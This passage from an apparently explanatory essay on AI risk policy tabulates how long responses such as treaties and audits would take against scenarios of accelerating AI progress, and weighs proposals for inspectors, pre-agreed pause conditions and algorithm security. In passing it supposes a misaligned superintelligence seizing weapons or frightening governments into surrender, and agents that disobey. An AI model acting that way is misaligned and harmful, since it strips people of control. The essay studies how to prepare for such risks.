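The next table compares the time available in these three cases with the time five responses would need. Four of the times needed come from examples already mentioned: OpenAI's replacement for the shelved model, the period between its July disclosure and the Accord's standards, the wait for the first Illinois audits, and New START. The fifth, for securing AI companies, is the upper end of an estimate by Christiano. The other columns show the spare time in months if people accept the warning immediately.

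| Response | Months needed | Steady pace | Rising pace | Tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back a model and fix it | 2 | +46 | +13 | +3 |
| Agree on voluntary standards and apply them | 6 | +42 | +9 | −1 |
| Secure AI companies against theft | 12 | +36 | +3 | −7 |
| Pass a law and begin audits | 18 | +30 | −3 | −13 |
| Negotiate and ratify a treaty | 22 | +26 | −7 | −17 |

The responses most likely to work also take the longest. If AI advances at a steady pace, there is time even for a treaty, with more than two years to spare, but at the tenfold pace only a decision inside a company would come in time, and holding back one model would do little against a misaligned superintelligence.

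People won't accept the warning immediately, either. The Senate inquiry started 120 days after the agents' first known note. A delay that long would use up four of the five months in the fastest case.

The rising pace is deceptive in a different way, because much of the progress would come late. AI would have covered less than a fifth of the distance after six months and about half after 11, but the second half would take little more than four months. Suppose that people could bring the pace back down to the 2026 level. If they did so in month 6, they would have another 39 months before AI covered the rest of the distance. Waiting for clearer evidence would leave them much less time, with less than 20 months if they acted in month 12 and less than three if they acted in month 15.

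If AI also has to spend two years building factories and robots after the research is done, the three cases take 72, 39 and 29 months. Every response in the table would then come in time. At the tenfold pace, a treaty would come seven months early. If AI could start building on the day of the warning, the two faster cases would still take 24 months, and a treaty would come two months early.

Two years of construction therefore add more time than slowing research from the tenfold pace to the rising one, which adds only about ten months. But an AI that could win by seizing existing weapons or frightening governments into surrender would not need those two years, and the first set of numbers would apply again. The estimates also assume that people notice the construction and understand what it is for.

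### Preparing before the warning

People can gain time by getting convincing evidence earlier, by responding faster once they have it, or by delaying the moment when AI could win a war. Chan and colleagues propose policies of all three kinds. They argue that governments must prepare them in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

One proposal for getting evidence earlier would require standard reports on automated research and might place independent inspectors inside AI companies. The US already places inspectors at nuclear power stations. An inspector working at OpenAI in May could have asked about the message board without waiting for the company to decide that it was an incident. The inspector would still have had to recognise its importance, and some of OpenAI's own staff didn't.

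A government could respond faster if it decided in advance the conditions under which AI development may continue. Chan and colleagues mention limits on how much AI may improve within a given period, and requirements for good monitoring before automated research is scaled up. They also suggest that governments and data centre operators work out how to pause particular AI research tasks. With the conditions and the method both agreed, officials could pause the work within hours, instead of arguing for months about when to do so while AI progress was speeding up.

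A weakness of setting conditions in advance is that people can disagree about whether they have been met, as they already do about Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration. If the people who measure the pace would also have to stop work, they will be tempted to treat a measurement of 1.97 as clearly below a threshold of 2. Outside measurement would help, as would requiring the company to stop unless it can show that it is below the threshold.

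Governments might also use AI to speed up their own decisions. Using it to draft rules and read reports is sensible, but asking it whether to shut down AI would be much less so.

Researchers at RAND propose a broader version of the same idea. As Clark (2026) summarizes it in *Import AI 473*, their strategy is to spend money now on keeping options open, since nobody knows how close the danger is or whether countries could agree on restraint. The US would write emergency plans and develop technology for checking that other countries keep an agreement. It would also be able to switch to a harsher strategy, such as a verified global moratorium, if the danger proved close. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares the present US approach to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

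Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, would make the country better able to withstand the effects of advanced AI rather than try to change how fast AI develops. This wouldn't require rivals to agree, and much of the work would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. It would work less well in a fast takeoff, because a country can't strengthen its defences quickly enough to keep up with a threat that makes several years' worth of progress every few months.

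All of these plans require money and political attention in advance, and both are hard to get before an emergency. The plans could also be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow research might use it against every company except one it favours.

### Pausing now or later

Yudkowsky and Soares want AI companies to stop developing more advanced AI now. Constantin reports that Christiano has a narrower proposal, which is for developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Christiano thinks that protecting them would take at least months, and possibly six to 12. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of the companies' work on algorithms.

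Theft matters so much because a pause by one company gains no more time than its lead over the next company that doesn't pause. If the leader is six months ahead and stops for a year, its closest rival catches up after six months and keeps going. If the rival can steal the leader's methods, it may catch up in weeks. Security work makes a later slowdown much more useful, though it doesn't make AI safe by itself.

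In the timetable with a rising pace, a 12-month pause that everyone observed would extend the 15 months to 27, long enough for a treaty like New START, which would otherwise come seven months too late. The pause would have to stop the acceleration as well as the release of new models.

Several senators at the September hearing objected that China wouldn't join a pause. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst. Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried about falling behind. Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so tightly would allow uncontrolled AI agents into its economy. Gallego has a point about agents that disobey, but the Chinese government might restrict those and still race to build more powerful AI that it believed it could control. The objection is strong against a long pause by the US alone, but weaker against Christiano's proposal.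 American algorithms that a rival can steal help the rival too, so the US would lose less of its lead than it seems by stopping work on them for a few months.

Another objection is that companies should save the pause for later, when more capable AI could do more of the safety research and clearer evidence of danger would persuade more people to agree to it. This would be a good argument if companies could count on stopping at the right moment. But as AI progress speeds up, that moment may last only a few weeks, and Christiano, in his interview with Patel, doubts that companies assess risk well enough to notice when things start to go wrong. Companies that wait would also be attempting their first pause in an emergency.

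Even if everyone joined in, a pause would delay medical treatments and other benefits, and companies that kept buying chips during it could move faster afterwards. If nothing bad had happened by the end, many people would conclude that the warning had been false and would be harder to persuade the next time, as Israel's leaders were in October 1973.

Christiano admits that few people share his view. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Their agreement would make the decision quick, but reaching it would be slow, and nobody has given a date for it.
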